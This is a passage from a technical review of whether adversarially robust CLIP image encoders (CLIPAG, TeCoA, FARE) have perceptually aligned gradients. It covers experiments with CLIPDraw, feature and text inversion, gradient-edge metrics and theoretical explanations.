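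The copies in the third step are the multiview augmentation. They help because a precise arrangement of pixel values may raise the score in one framing but lose its effect when the picture shifts slightly, whereas a shifted drawing of a cat still looks like a cat. Frans and colleagues warned that without augmentation, optimization often produces images that satisfy the numerical objective "but are unrecognizable to humans". Their own curve drawings became nonsense without it, although CLIP scored them highly. They also tried keeping the augmentation but optimizing pixels instead of curves, which gave interesting textures without coherent shapes, so original CLIP needed both workarounds.

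Having fewer values to adjust does not solve the problem by itself. Salvatore and colleagues repeated their experiment on 32-by-32-pixel images, which have only 3,072 values, and still found the original CLIP about as badly misaligned with human perception as standard image classifiers.

The VQGAN+CLIP method, from *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), uses a pretrained image generator instead of curves. It uses CLIP's gradient to change the generator's latent vector, the list of numbers the generator turns into a picture. Crowson and colleagues found the gradient from a single image quite noisy, so they averaged it over random crops with flips, colour changes and added noise. The pictures could still contain patches of unwanted texture, which they reduced by penalizing large values in the latent vector.

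*CLIPstyler* (Kwon and Ye, 2021) changes the style of a photograph to fit a text such as "oil painting". Optimizing the pixels directly did not produce the texture Kwon and Ye wanted, so they trained a small network to redraw the photograph, with a new network for each photograph and text. Training takes about 40 seconds. The program cuts 64 random patches from the result, shifts their perspective, and compares each patch's embedding with that of the original photograph. The network is trained to make this difference point in the same direction as the difference between the text embeddings of the style and of the word "Photo". The program ignores patches that already fit the style very well, because otherwise the network concentrates on the easiest patches and overdoes them.

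If adversarial fine-tuning fixes the gradients, all three programs should still work when someone removes the workarounds.

### CLIPAG inside CLIPDraw

Ganz and Elad focused on CLIPDraw because it has no image generator that could supply recognizable shapes. Its curves also start in random positions, so whatever appears in the drawing must come from the gradients. They asked ChatGPT for 100 artistic prompts similar to those in the CLIPDraw paper, then used both the original CLIP and CLIPAG to draw each one, with and without augmentation. The architecture and settings stayed the same.

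They scored the drawings automatically in two ways. A CLIP model with an added layer trained on human ratings of more than 250,000 images predicted an aesthetic score from 1 to 10 for each drawing. They then used these scores, not human judges, to calculate a preference rate, the share of comparisons in which one encoder's drawing scored higher than the other's.

The second measured how well the drawings matched their prompts, using two larger CLIP models, a ConvNeXt and a ViT-H/14. Each model gave a similarity score and also picked the best match for each drawing from all 100 prompts. Retrieval precision is the share of correct picks, and guessing would give 1%.

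| Measure | Original CLIP, no augmentation | CLIPAG, no augmentation | Original CLIP, with augmentation | CLIPAG, with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval precision, ConvNeXt | 2% | 19% | 31% | 52% |
| Retrieval precision, ViT-H/14 | 1% | 32% | 70% | 72% |
| Similarity, ConvNeXt | 27.1 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 36.0 |
| Similarity, ViT-H/14 | 18.1 | 26.3 | 31.6 | 32.0 |
| Mean aesthetic score | 3.70 | 3.98 | 4.14 | 4.31 |
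| Aesthetic preference rate | 22% | 78% | 34% | 66% |

Without augmentation, both judges were at or near the level of guessing on original CLIP's drawings. With CLIPAG, they found the right prompt for 19 and 32 drawings out of 100. This is the best numerical evidence that adversarial fine-tuning puts information about the text into CLIP's gradients in a form that other models can recognize. Original CLIP would have scored its own drawings differently than the judges did. Ganz and Elad (2024) later reran CLIPDraw without augmentation in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, and CLIP matched its own drawings to their prompts with high confidence although they looked meaningless.

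The gradients are still far from sufficient, since the judges failed on at least two thirds of CLIPAG's drawings. Augmentation helped original CLIP more than adversarial fine-tuning did. With augmentation, original CLIP reached 31% and 70%, well above CLIPAG without augmentation, and also had a higher mean aesthetic score. In the 2024 paper, Ganz and Elad took CLIPAG's reliance on augmentation as a sign that its gradients were not informative enough to produce realistic images from a single view.

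When both encoders had augmentation, the ConvNeXt judge matched 21 more drawings to the right prompt with CLIPAG, but the ViT-H/14 judge matched only two more. With 100 drawings and a precision near 70%, chance alone would typically move the figure by four or five points, so the ViT-H/14 result is compatible with no improvement. The gains without augmentation are much too large to be explained by chance.

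### How far to trust the judges

In the 2024 paper, Ganz and Elad showed that a CLIP judge's score is easy to inflate. They attacked an ordinary ViT-B/32 judge with a budget of 2/255, which raised its score for images of noise from 0.203 to 0.304, marginally above the 0.303 it gave to unattacked pictures from a leading image editor. That attack used the judge's own gradients, whereas the judges in the CLIPDraw experiment were different networks from the guide and were not fooled by the drawings that fooled original CLIP.

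The models' training data may also have biased the comparison. Both judges are OpenCLIP models trained on LAION data, and so is CLIPAG's starting model, but CLIPDraw's published program uses OpenAI's CLIP. If Ganz and Elad kept that model as the baseline, it differed from CLIPAG in its starting weights as well as in adversarial fine-tuning, and the judges may have more in common with CLIPAG. This could explain some of the small gains with augmentation. It probably doesn't explain the large gains without augmentation, because the gradient figure used OpenCLIP's original weights and their gradients were still noise. Ganz and Elad expected the opposite bias, because the judges had no adversarial training and so probably resembled original CLIP more.

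Retrieval precision can also be high for a poor picture, because CLIPDraw sometimes writes words from the prompt into the drawing. For example, Frans and colleagues show a drawing for "Yeti taking a selfie" with letters resembling "Yeti" in a corner. A judge that can recognize the letters could pick the right prompt even if the drawing had no recognizable yeti. The aesthetic score doesn't depend on the prompt, so an attractive drawing of the wrong subject can score well.

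### VQGAN+CLIP and CLIPStyler

To test VQGAN+CLIP, Ganz and Elad picked 100 random captions from MS-COCO, a dataset of captioned everyday photographs, and generated one picture per caption with each encoder. The average similarity, measured by the ViT-H/14 judge, was 33.4 with original CLIP and 34.3 with CLIPAG. This 0.9-point difference is much smaller than the 8.2 points CLIPAG gained on the same judge in CLIPDraw without augmentation, and Ganz and Elad do not report how much the scores varied between captions.

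One would expect a small gain here because the generator supplies much of the picture's structure, leaving less for better gradients to contribute. But when Ganz and Elad removed the augmentation in the 2024 paper, original CLIP produced meaningless pictures even with the generator. They showed this only in a figure, and compared original CLIP with a newer model of theirs rather than with CLIPAG.

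Ganz and Elad also present their CLIPStyler results as figures. They replaced CLIP with CLIPAG in the complete program and found CLIPAG's pictures more convincing. They then repeated the test without the network that redraws the photograph. Original CLIP failed completely, as Kwon and Ye had found with pixel optimization, while CLIPAG produced much better results. Like the CLIPDraw drawings, these results suggest that CLIPAG helps most when the fewest workarounds remain.

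### Heatmaps from GradCAM

Ganz and Elad also expected better gradients to help explain CLIP's decisions. They tested this with GradCAM, a method that shows which parts of a picture contributed most to a score. It multiplies the features at a late layer of the network by the gradient of the score with respect to those features, then enlarges the result into a heatmap over the picture.

The Ganz and Elad supplement shows heatmaps for four targets in ImageNet photographs: a dog, a parrot, cars and a monkey. CLIPAG's heatmaps fitted the objects better than original CLIP's, which fitted poorly. A 20-step attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255 then lowered the image's similarity to a text such as "a cat" and raised it for "not a cat". This changed original CLIP's heatmaps a great deal and CLIPAG's much less. If every colour value changes by the full 8/255, the total change has an L2 length of about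 12, eight times the limit in CLIPAG's training. The stability of CLIPAG's heatmaps is impressive given that it was trained on such small perturbations.

Four examples cannot establish how often this happens. Ganz and Elad also note that GradCAM was designed for convolutional networks and works less well on vision transformers. Counting how often the hottest point falls on the object would have been a stronger test. The heatmaps also provide little evidence about the pixel gradients. GradCAM uses gradients at a late layer, where ViT-B/32 has only a 7 by 7 grid of patches, so it can roughly locate the dog but cannot show whether the pixel gradients contain a dog's ears.

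### What a human test would add

Ganz and Elad did not test whether people could identify the gradients or the drawings, although tests with people were fairly common in this line of work. Crowson and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well pictures matched 12 prompts, and VQGAN+CLIP averaged 4.6. Kwon and Ye had 20 people rate variants of CLIPStyler on a similar scale. Removing a workaround clearly lowered the score, from 3.92 for the complete program to 2.61 without augmentation and 1.69 without the comparison of patches.

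Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) provide a more exact template for such a test in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They began with white noise and changed it by gradient descent until a network's activations at a chosen layer matched those for a photograph. People then sorted the resulting images into 16 categories, where guessing would be correct about 6% of the time. When the images were matched at a late layer of an ordinary network, people did barely better than guessing.

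Adversarial training made the images significantly more recognizable in both architectures that Feather and colleagues trained for comparison, ResNet50 and AlexNet, while training on random changes of the same size did not. To test whether smoother images alone explained the benefit, they added a smoothness penalty to the optimization for an ordinary AlexNet. The penalty helped, but less than adversarial training did. Even with adversarial training, images from late layers were harder for people to recognize than photographs.

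Feather and colleagues found no significant relation between how robust 25 adversarially trained networks were and how recognizable their images were (correlation 0.31, p = 0.099), though a modest relation is possible. Still, high robust accuracy is no substitute for looking at the gradients, and a model trained with a small perturbation budget, as CLIPAG was, won't necessarily have less recognizable gradients than a more robust one.

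The same design would suit CLIP. People could see a gradient, or a drawing that started from random curves, and choose from a list the text that produced it. Ganz and Elad gave their CLIP judges this task, so the answers would be directly comparable. Using several texts with each photograph would show whether the gradient follows the text or only the outlines in the picture. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published such a test on a robust CLIP encoder.

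The closest human evidence on robust CLIP concerns its embeddings rather than its gradients. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) used tests in which people decide which of two images is more similar to a third. Distances between robust CLIP encoders' embeddings predicted people's choices significantly better than those of the original encoders, without any training on such choices. This makes it more plausible that robust CLIP depends on features that people notice. But an encoder could judge the similarity of existing images as people do even if following its gradients produced unrecognizable ones.

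A model with recognizable gradients may still categorize pictures differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be near 50%, because each person's choice matched exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers. The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

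Researchers have also tried to measure gradients without human viewers. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compares the gradients of image classifiers with an independent estimate of the direction that makes a picture more probable as a natural image. The agreement rose with robustness, then fell in excessively robust models. A comparable test for CLIP would need an estimate that depends on the text, which a text-to-image diffusion model could supply. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the edges in a gradient coincide with the edges in the photograph, and included seven vision-language models. However, a gradient that traced the photograph's outlines regardless of the text would also score well on this test.

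## Do TeCoA and FARE encoders show the same gradients?

TeCoA and FARE are designed to keep CLIP accurate under attack, and neither explicitly trains for recognizable gradients. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that both methods produce them anyway. TeCoA usually does somewhat better than FARE, although several of these tests use ImageNet classes, which are also TeCoA's training targets.

### Comparing edges in the gradient with edges in the picture

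A noisy gradient changes sign from pixel to pixel all over the image, while a gradient that follows objects tends to change sign along their outlines. In image classifiers, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found that the strength of the gradient correlates positively with the picture's edges in robust models, and weakly negatively in non-robust ones. Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), which Wang and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, turns this kind of overlap into a score that also works for CLIP:

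1. Show the model a picture and note which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes it prefers. Compute the gradient of the classification loss for that class with respect to the pixels.
2. Replace each entry of the gradient with its sign, or with zero if the chosen setting treats the entry as too small. Draw positive entries as white, negative ones as black and zeros as grey, and merge the three colour channels into one greyscale picture.
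3. Convert the original picture to greyscale as well, and smooth both pictures in the same way.
4. Measure how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel, and mark only the strongest edges, for example the top 5%.
5. Measure how well the two edge maps overlap, and average the result over several pictures.

Using signs removes differences in the size of the gradients, which can depend on how a model scales its output. One of the overlap measures is the Dice score. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of marked pixels in the two maps, it is

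$$\text{Dice}(A,B)=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

Identical maps score 1, and unrelated maps that each mark 5% of the pixels score about 0.05.

The method has many settings, such as the amount of smoothing and the threshold for an edge, and Wang and colleagues considered 4,608 combinations of them. In their main test, they used the combination that spread the models' scores furthest apart for each set of ten pictures. They could make this choice without knowing which models are robust.

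### Gradient structure in seven CLIP models

Wang and colleagues then compared the scores with robust accuracy. For CLIP, they attacked seven encoders on 513 ImageNet images that all seven had classified correctly. They used 50-step PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255, twice the largest radius used to train any of these encoders.

| Image encoder | Adversarial fine-tuning | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
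| ViT-L/14 | TeCoA4 | 30.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | TeCoA | 24.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | TeCoA | 17.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | FARE | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | FARE | 8.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | LEAF | 3.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | None (original CLIP) | 0% |

Abad Rocamora and colleagues took LEAF's image encoder from FARE, most likely in the version trained at 2/255, which would explain its low position.

Seven models form 21 pairs. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs in which the model with the higher robust accuracy also has the higher SGA score, and random guessing would average 0.5. Average agreement was 0.80 on CelebA-HQ (celebrity portraits) and 0.77 on Places365 (photographs of places). A random ordering of seven models would get at least 17 of the 21 pairs right (an agreement of 0.81) only about 3% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be a coincidence, though it rests on very few models. Agreement was similar with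 settings fixed in advance on ordinary image classifiers, at 0.77 on CelebA-HQ and 0.80 on Places365, so the result doesn't depend much on choosing new settings for each dataset.

To check whether the positions of the gradient values matter, Wang and colleagues moved each pixel's values to a random new position, using the same shuffle for every model. This keeps all the values but destroys any shape they form. Agreement fell from 0.80 to 0.56 on the portraits and from 0.77 to 0.39 on the places, so nearly all of the useful information in the CLIP models was in the positions. In ordinary image classifiers, agreement stayed between 0.69 and 0.89 after shuffling, so their gradient values predict much of the robustness order even without their positions.

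Other measures can predict robustness about as well as SGA without using shapes. One older method estimates how far a picture is from the point where the model's prediction would change, by dividing the top class's lead over the others by the length of the gradient. On the same CLIP models, its agreement with robust accuracy was 0.78 on the portraits and 0.71 on the places. SGA's good agreement with robust accuracy therefore doesn't show that recognizable shapes are necessary for robustness.

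*Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) provides separate evidence that adversarial fine-tuning changes which parts of an image affect a model's output. It compares attribution maps, which show how much each pixel contributes to the output, for brain-activity decoders based on CLIP, TeCoA and FARE. The maps are broadly spread out for all three encoders, but those for TeCoA and FARE highlight substantially different regions from CLIP's.

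### Why the most robust model ranks fifth

TeCoA4 on ViT-L/14 has the highest robust accuracy of the seven models, but it ranks fifth by gradient structure on 84% of the sets of ten portraits and on every set of ten places. Moving one model from first to fifth reverses four of the 21 pairs, which alone lowers agreement between the two rankings from 1 to 0.81. When Wang and colleagues moved TeCoA4 to fifth in the robustness ranking without reordering the others, agreement rose to 0.97 on the portraits and 0.96 on the places. Because they chose that position to fit the scores, the higher agreement isn't evidence that TeCoA4 belongs in fifth place, but it does show that SGA ranks the other six models in almost the same order as robustness does.

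The three ViT-L/14 models, TeCoA4, LEAF and original CLIP, therefore take the last three places in the usual SGA ranking. Among them, the order by gradient structure matches the order by robustness. TeCoA4 may rank low because of its network rather than its training. The ViT-L/14 models also come from OpenAI's weights, while the other four come from OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B, so the cause could be the network's size, its patches or its original training data. Wang and colleagues do not explain the disagreement.

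TeCoA4's first place in the attack test also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues connected five encoders to LLaVA and attacked its answers to questions about pictures, again with a budget of 8/255. FARE4 kept 91% of the answers correct, LEAF 87% and TeCoA4 85%. TeCoA's training to separate ImageNet classes may be more useful for classifying ImageNet pictures.

The type of network also changes how the gradients look. In Wang and colleagues' examples, gradients from ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, form fairly continuous patterns, while gradients from ViTs break up into patches. These patches fit the grid in original CLIP's gradients. Within the CLIP pool, agreement was perfect for the two ConvNeXt models and between 0.88 and 0.91 for the ViTs. However, two models form only one pair. Both results are also best cases, because Wang and colleagues chose the settings for this comparison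 using the known robustness order.

That one ConvNeXt pair also allows a fair comparison of TeCoA with FARE, because both encoders have the same architecture, starting weights, training images and attack radius. TeCoA's gradients matched the image's edges better than FARE's did.

But matching existing edges better does not always make a gradient more useful for following a text prompt. If the picture is an empty wall and the text is "a dog", a useful gradient would begin to form a dog where the picture has no edges, and it would get a low SGA score. Wang and colleagues never test this, because they use only one class per picture, the model's top prediction. For a portrait, which may have no correct ImageNet class, the top prediction can differ between two models. They also use no free text prompts or human judgements, so the scores are evidence that the gradients are orderly, but the gradients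 may not look like what a text describes.

### Rebuilding a photograph from its embedding

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues started from a blank canvas, so the shapes could not have come from a photograph. They used the two ConvNeXt-B encoders from the table, one trained with TeCoA and one with FARE, both at 4/255.

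In their first experiment, called feature inversion, they kept only the embedding of a photograph $x$ and searched for a picture $\hat{x}$ with a matching embedding:

$$\max_{\hat{x}}\;\cos(f(\hat{x}),f(x))$$

The search starts from a uniformly grey image with random noise of at most 8/255 per colour value. It then takes 500 steps of APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically. The only constraints are that colour values stay in the valid range and that the total change has an L2 norm of at most 100. Spread evenly, a change of that size would move every colour value by about a quarter of its range. The limit is about 67 times the one used in CLIPAG's training, which leaves room for a complete picture to form. The search uses no image generator or multiview augmentation.

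Reconstructing a picture from its embedding produces noise with the original CLIP, but with either robust encoder it recovers the right subjects, colours and layout, and even small details such as lettering. The embedding can't determine every pixel, because it has only 640 numbers and the picture has 150,528. When Croce and colleagues started from different random noise, they got slightly shifted or mirrored versions of the same scene. This suggests that the robust embedding records what is in the photograph more precisely than where it is.

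They also measured the reconstructions of 100 photographs from MS-COCO with DINO, an image encoder trained without text or labels. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the original photograph and its reconstruction, as judged by three different encoders:

| Encoder used for the reconstruction | Original CLIP as judge | DINO as judge | Robust DINO as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
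| TeCoA | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| FARE | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

The noise reconstructed with original CLIP gets an almost perfect score for similarity to the photograph when original CLIP is used to measure it, but a very low score with either DINO encoder. The reconstructions from TeCoA and FARE score much higher with both DINO encoders, and TeCoA's score highest. Croce and colleagues also describe TeCoA's as slightly sharper. With original CLIP, FARE's reconstructions score higher than TeCoA's, as one might expect because FARE is trained to match original CLIP's embeddings.

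Croce and colleagues made robust DINO by applying FARE's loss to a ViT-B/16. Its reconstructions often have a square pattern, which they attribute to the transformer's patches. Their TeCoA and FARE pictures come from ConvNeXt encoders, so the same training might give less attractive pictures on the ViT encoders that most other work uses.

### From a text to a picture

The second experiment, text inversion, follows the same procedure but uses the embedding of a text instead of a photograph. Original CLIP again produces noise, while both robust encoders produce pictures with clearly recognizable features of what the text describes. This is the most direct evidence that TeCoA and FARE have perceptually aligned gradients, because the starting image contains no object and only the text specifies what to draw.

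Some of the texts refer to famous paintings and public figures, and Croce and colleagues conclude that CLIP memorized such subjects during its original training. These are probably easy cases, because the web has many similar pictures of a famous painting. An ordinary scene with several objects would be a harder test. The evidence is example pictures, without scores for text inversion or ratings by independent viewers.

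Pictures made from texts are less realistic than those made from photographs' embeddings. Croce and colleagues suspect that the cause is the modality gap, the separation of CLIP's image and text embeddings into different regions of the shared space. Matching a picture to a text therefore pushes its embedding toward a point where image embeddings aren't normally found. A text also specifies much less than a photograph's embedding, which contains information about the background, lighting and angle that "a red bicycle" leaves out.

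Croce and colleagues repeated the experiment with multiview augmentation, following Ganz and Elad's set-up. Each step used 32 copies of the picture, with random changes in colour and position and parts cut out. The pictures improved for all encoders, but those from TeCoA and FARE were still clearly better than the original CLIP's and had much less fine-grained noise.

### Can another model recognize the target?

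Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, measured how often following the gradient towards a text adds something that a different kind of model can recognize. They assigned each ImageNet photograph a target class other than its true one, then changed the pixels over 20 steps to raise the similarity to the target's text and lower the similarity to the true class. They did this with ViT-B/32 versions of the original CLIP, TeCoA and FARE encoders, and checked the resulting images with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, without any text encoder.

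The table shows how often the target was among the judge's five most likely classes, for 300 combinations of photograph and target at each L∞ budget:

| Encoder followed | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| FARE | 0.7% | 8.0% | 19.0% |
| TeCoA | 0.3% | 12.3% | 29.3% |

At 4/255, no encoder's gradients added much that the judge could recognize. At 64/255, where each colour value can change by up to a quarter of its range, the robust encoders did far better than the non-robust ones. Two other adversarially fine-tuned encoders reached 26% and 21%, so the effect isn't limited to TeCoA and FARE.

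Ranking the encoders by their own similarity scores gave the opposite order. At the largest budget, the average similarity between the changed picture and the target text was 0.49 for original CLIP, 0.38 for FARE and 0.32 for TeCoA. For each robust encoder, the judge tended to find more evidence of the target in pictures whose similarity rose more, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.51, but there was no detectable relation for original CLIP. A CLIP score can therefore help compare pictures made with the same robust encoder, but it is a poor way to compare encoders.

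For comparison, Yang and Zhou blended photographs half and half with a real picture of the target class. This raised the share of images with the target in the judge's top five by 32 percentage points, slightly more than TeCoA did. On their main measure, which compares the judge's output for the target with its output for other classes, TeCoA scored 5.24 and the blend 5.37. The blend scored only 4.65 when they repeated it on other photographs, so this test doesn't show whether TeCoA's gradients add as much evidence as half of a real picture.

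TeCoA's advantage over FARE is harder to interpret. The TeCoA encoder was the original release, trained with a budget of only 1/255, while the FARE encoder was labelled as trained at 4/255, although Yang and Zhou could not confirm that label. The larger labelled budget did not lead to more recognizable changes. But every target was an ImageNet class, which may favour TeCoA. Testing prompts about things outside ImageNet would be fairer, but would require a different classifier because this ResNet-50 can only assign ImageNet classes.

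## Why would robustness make gradients recognizable?

The losses that train TeCoA, FARE and CLIPAG reward stable embeddings. Gradients that look like dogs or teapots appear even though none of these losses rewards them. Researchers have offered several explanations, most of them developed on image classifiers with a fixed list of classes. CLIP instead scores an image by its cosine similarity to a text, so some of these explanations hold only partly for CLIP, and one does not hold at all.

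### The gradient of a cosine similarity

Let $u=f(x)$ be the image embedding, and write $\hat u$ and $\hat v$ for the image and text embeddings scaled to length 1, so that the score is $S=\hat u\cdot\hat v$. Moving $u$ along its own direction changes only its length, which the cosine ignores. The derivative therefore contains only the part of the text embedding that is perpendicular to the image embedding:

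$$\nabla_u S=\frac{\hat v-S\,\hat u}{\|u\|}$$

The chain rule carries the gradient from the embedding back to the pixels by multiplying it by the transpose of the Jacobian $J$, a table of how each number in the embedding responds to each colour value. For ViT-B/32, $J$ has 512 rows and 150,528 columns.

$$\nabla_x S=\frac{1}{\|u\|}\,J^\top(\hat v-S\,\hat u)$$

The perpendicular part of the text embedding has length $\sqrt{1-S^2}$, which is 0.95 for a typical score of 0.3, so nearly all of the embedding contributes to the gradient. Dividing by $\|u\|$ scales the gradient without changing its pattern.

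Each row of $J$ has the shape of an image. The gradient is a weighted sum of these 512 images, with the weights set by the text. If every row looks like static, the gradient will look like static for every prompt, however good the text encoder is.

Linear algebra can sort the same sum by strength. The Jacobian splits into at most 512 pairs, each linking a pixel pattern $b_i$ to a direction $a_i$ in the embedding space. The gain $\sigma_i$ says how far the embedding moves when someone adds a little of the pattern to the image. With $w=\hat v-S\hat u$,

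$$\nabla_x S=\frac{1}{\|u\|}\sum_i\sigma_i\,(a_i\cdot w)\,b_i$$

If two pixel patterns have equal weight for a given text but gains of 50 and 1, the first appears 50 times as strongly in the gradient. The gradient's appearance therefore depends on which patterns move the embedding most.

Adversarial training pushes down whichever of these gains an attacker can exploit. An attacker with a small L2 budget $\epsilon$ can move the embedding by about $\epsilon$ times the largest gain, and can lower the similarity to a caption by about $\epsilon\|\nabla_x S\|$. FARE's loss penalizes the movement, and CLIPAG's penalizes the drop in similarity. (FARE's attacker has an L∞ budget and picks a different pattern, but the principle is the same.) However, this only makes gradients smaller, and training could in principle do that by weakening every pattern equally, which would leave the gradient as noisy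 as before. We still need to explain why the noise-like patterns lose their influence while the dog-like ones keep it.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

One simple answer comes from the artificial task that Tsipras and colleagues used to study accuracy. Suppose each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, one strong feature that equals $y$ 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features. Each weak feature is a random number with a mean of $0.04y$ and a standard deviation of 1, so its sign matches the label only 51.6% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is wrong only about 3 times in 100,000.

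The classifier is a weighted sum $w\cdot x$, so its gradient is $w$. Tsipras and colleagues proved that standard training of a support vector machine, a common linear classifier, puts at least half of the squared length of $w$ on the weak features, which here means a weight of at least 0.007 on each. Shown as an image, this part of the gradient would look like a faint, even haze.

Now let an attacker change every feature by up to 0.08. A weak feature with weight $w_i$ used to add $0.04w_i$ to the evidence for the correct label on average. After the attack it contributes

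$$w_i\,(0.04-0.08)=-0.04\,w_i$$

Any weight on the weak feature now does harm, so adversarial training sets that weight to zero. The same attack only reduces the strong feature from 1 to 0.92, so its sign doesn't change. The gradient now points entirely along the strong feature.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in a linear classifier for handwritten fives and sevens. The standard classifier used many pixels, including some very weakly related to the label, while the adversarially trained one used a small number of strongly related pixels. Adversarial training reduced the sum of the absolute weights from 41.1 to 13.7. An attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.2 could therefore move the score by at most 2.7, down from 8.2. Ordinary training on only the strongest pixels produced an even more robust classifier, so discarding weak features can produce robustness without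 attacks during training.

The explanation assumes that people see the strong features and overlook the weak ones. Tsipras and colleagues argue that people ignore changes as small as the attacker's, so a model that also ignores them should depend on features closer to those that people use. Adversarial training plausibly removes features that people overlook, but that doesn't guarantee that people would recognize the features that remain.

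The arithmetic also depends on the L∞ budget. An attacker needs a change of L2 length about 4 to fool a classifier that averages the weak features, but only 1 to fool one that uses the strong feature. Adversarial training with an L2 budget could therefore favour the weak features in this task. Yet CLIPAG used an L2 budget and still produced recognizable gradients, and Tsipras and colleagues saw features of the target class in image classifiers trained with either kind of budget. The toy model shows how adversarial training can remove weak features from a gradient, but real images must differ from it in some way that makes L2 training work too.

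### Distance to the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, looked for a direct link between a classifier's robustness and the appearance of its gradients. They defined robustness at an image $x$ as the L2 length of the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. For a linear classifier with two classes and the score $x\cdot z$, this distance is

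$$\rho(x)=\frac{|x\cdot z|}{\|z\|}=\|x\|\,|\cos\delta|$$

where $\delta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient $z$. The right-hand side also measures how closely the gradient resembles the image, which Etmann and colleagues call alignment. For an image of a given length, the classifier can only become more robust if its gradient looks more like the image or its negative.

The same identity holds approximately for some neural networks. If a network uses ReLU activations and has no bias terms, doubling all the colour values doubles its scores, and the difference between the top two scores behaves like the linear score above. Real networks have bias terms, which add an error that can be large.

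To test the idea, Etmann and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a penalty on the length of the loss gradient, at seven strengths. They also trained 16 networks on handwritten digits. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median robustness. On digits, it rose and then levelled off. But within a single ImageNet model, there was no visible relation between how hard a photograph was to attack and how well its gradient was aligned. They attribute this to the network's strong non-linearity.

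For CLIP the identity fails. Suppose an image encoder had no bias terms, so that doubling the colour values doubled the embedding. Its direction would stay the same, and so would the cosine similarity with any text. The score would not change along the direction of the image itself, which means

$$x\cdot\nabla_x S=0$$

If the score is a cosine and the encoder has no bias terms, alignment would be zero for every image and text, no matter how robust the encoder was. CLIP's encoders have bias terms, so this isn't exact, but the link between robustness and alignment still disappears with a cosine score. Like Structural Gradient Alignment, this measure is also higher when the gradient resembles the input image, regardless of the text.

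### Does it take adversarial training?

Recognizable gradients do not depend only on adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found them with randomized smoothing. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet pictures with added noise of standard deviation 0.5, and averaged each gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image. When they changed a photograph to raise the score of another class, with an L2 limit of 40 on the change, the photograph took on features of that class, whereas changes made using an ordinary network looked like grain.

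Kaur and colleagues also started from blurry random patterns with the same average colours and correlations as pictures of a class. The results resembled the class but often lacked overall coherence, and one picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. The gradients tended to form a single object with more noise, but scattered its features over the picture with less. They judged the results by eye and did not establish the cause.

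Random changes worked here perhaps because the noise was so large, since Feather and colleagues found that random changes as small as the adversarial ones did not help. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, noise of standard deviation 0.5 has an L2 length of about $0.5\times388=194$, roughly 130 times CLIPAG's budget. Random noise has to be very large to disturb the features that an attacker could reverse with a tiny, well-chosen change. Smoothing improved CLIP's gradients only partly, perhaps because CLIP was not trained on such noise.

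There is also some theory for smoothing. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) studies how a classifier's loss changes as the noise in its training images increases, and derives from this an objective that aligns gradients. This suggests that training with noise also teaches a classifier something about how the images themselves are distributed.

A model doesn't have to be very robust to have recognizable gradients. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that classifiers trained with small perturbation budgets also have them. These classifiers resist attacks poorly, but their accuracy on clean images is close to that of ordinary models. Ganz and Elad chose CLIPAG's small budget because of this result.

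The feature-based explanation fits this finding well. Tsipras and colleagues' rough rule for linear classifiers is that training with an L∞ budget $\epsilon$ removes features whose average agreement with the label is below $\epsilon$. In their toy task, any budget above 0.04 makes all 10,000 weak features useless. If natural images also contain many very weak features, a small budget could remove most of the noise from a gradient and still leave many moderately weak features for a stronger attacker to exploit.

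### Changes that no photograph would show

Natural photographs make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixels. Researchers often picture them as a thin, curved surface, called a manifold, inside the space of all images. Changing a photograph so that a dog's head is turned moves it along the surface, while adding static moves it off. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju argue in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that gradients become recognizable when a model responds much less to changes off the manifold than to changes along it.

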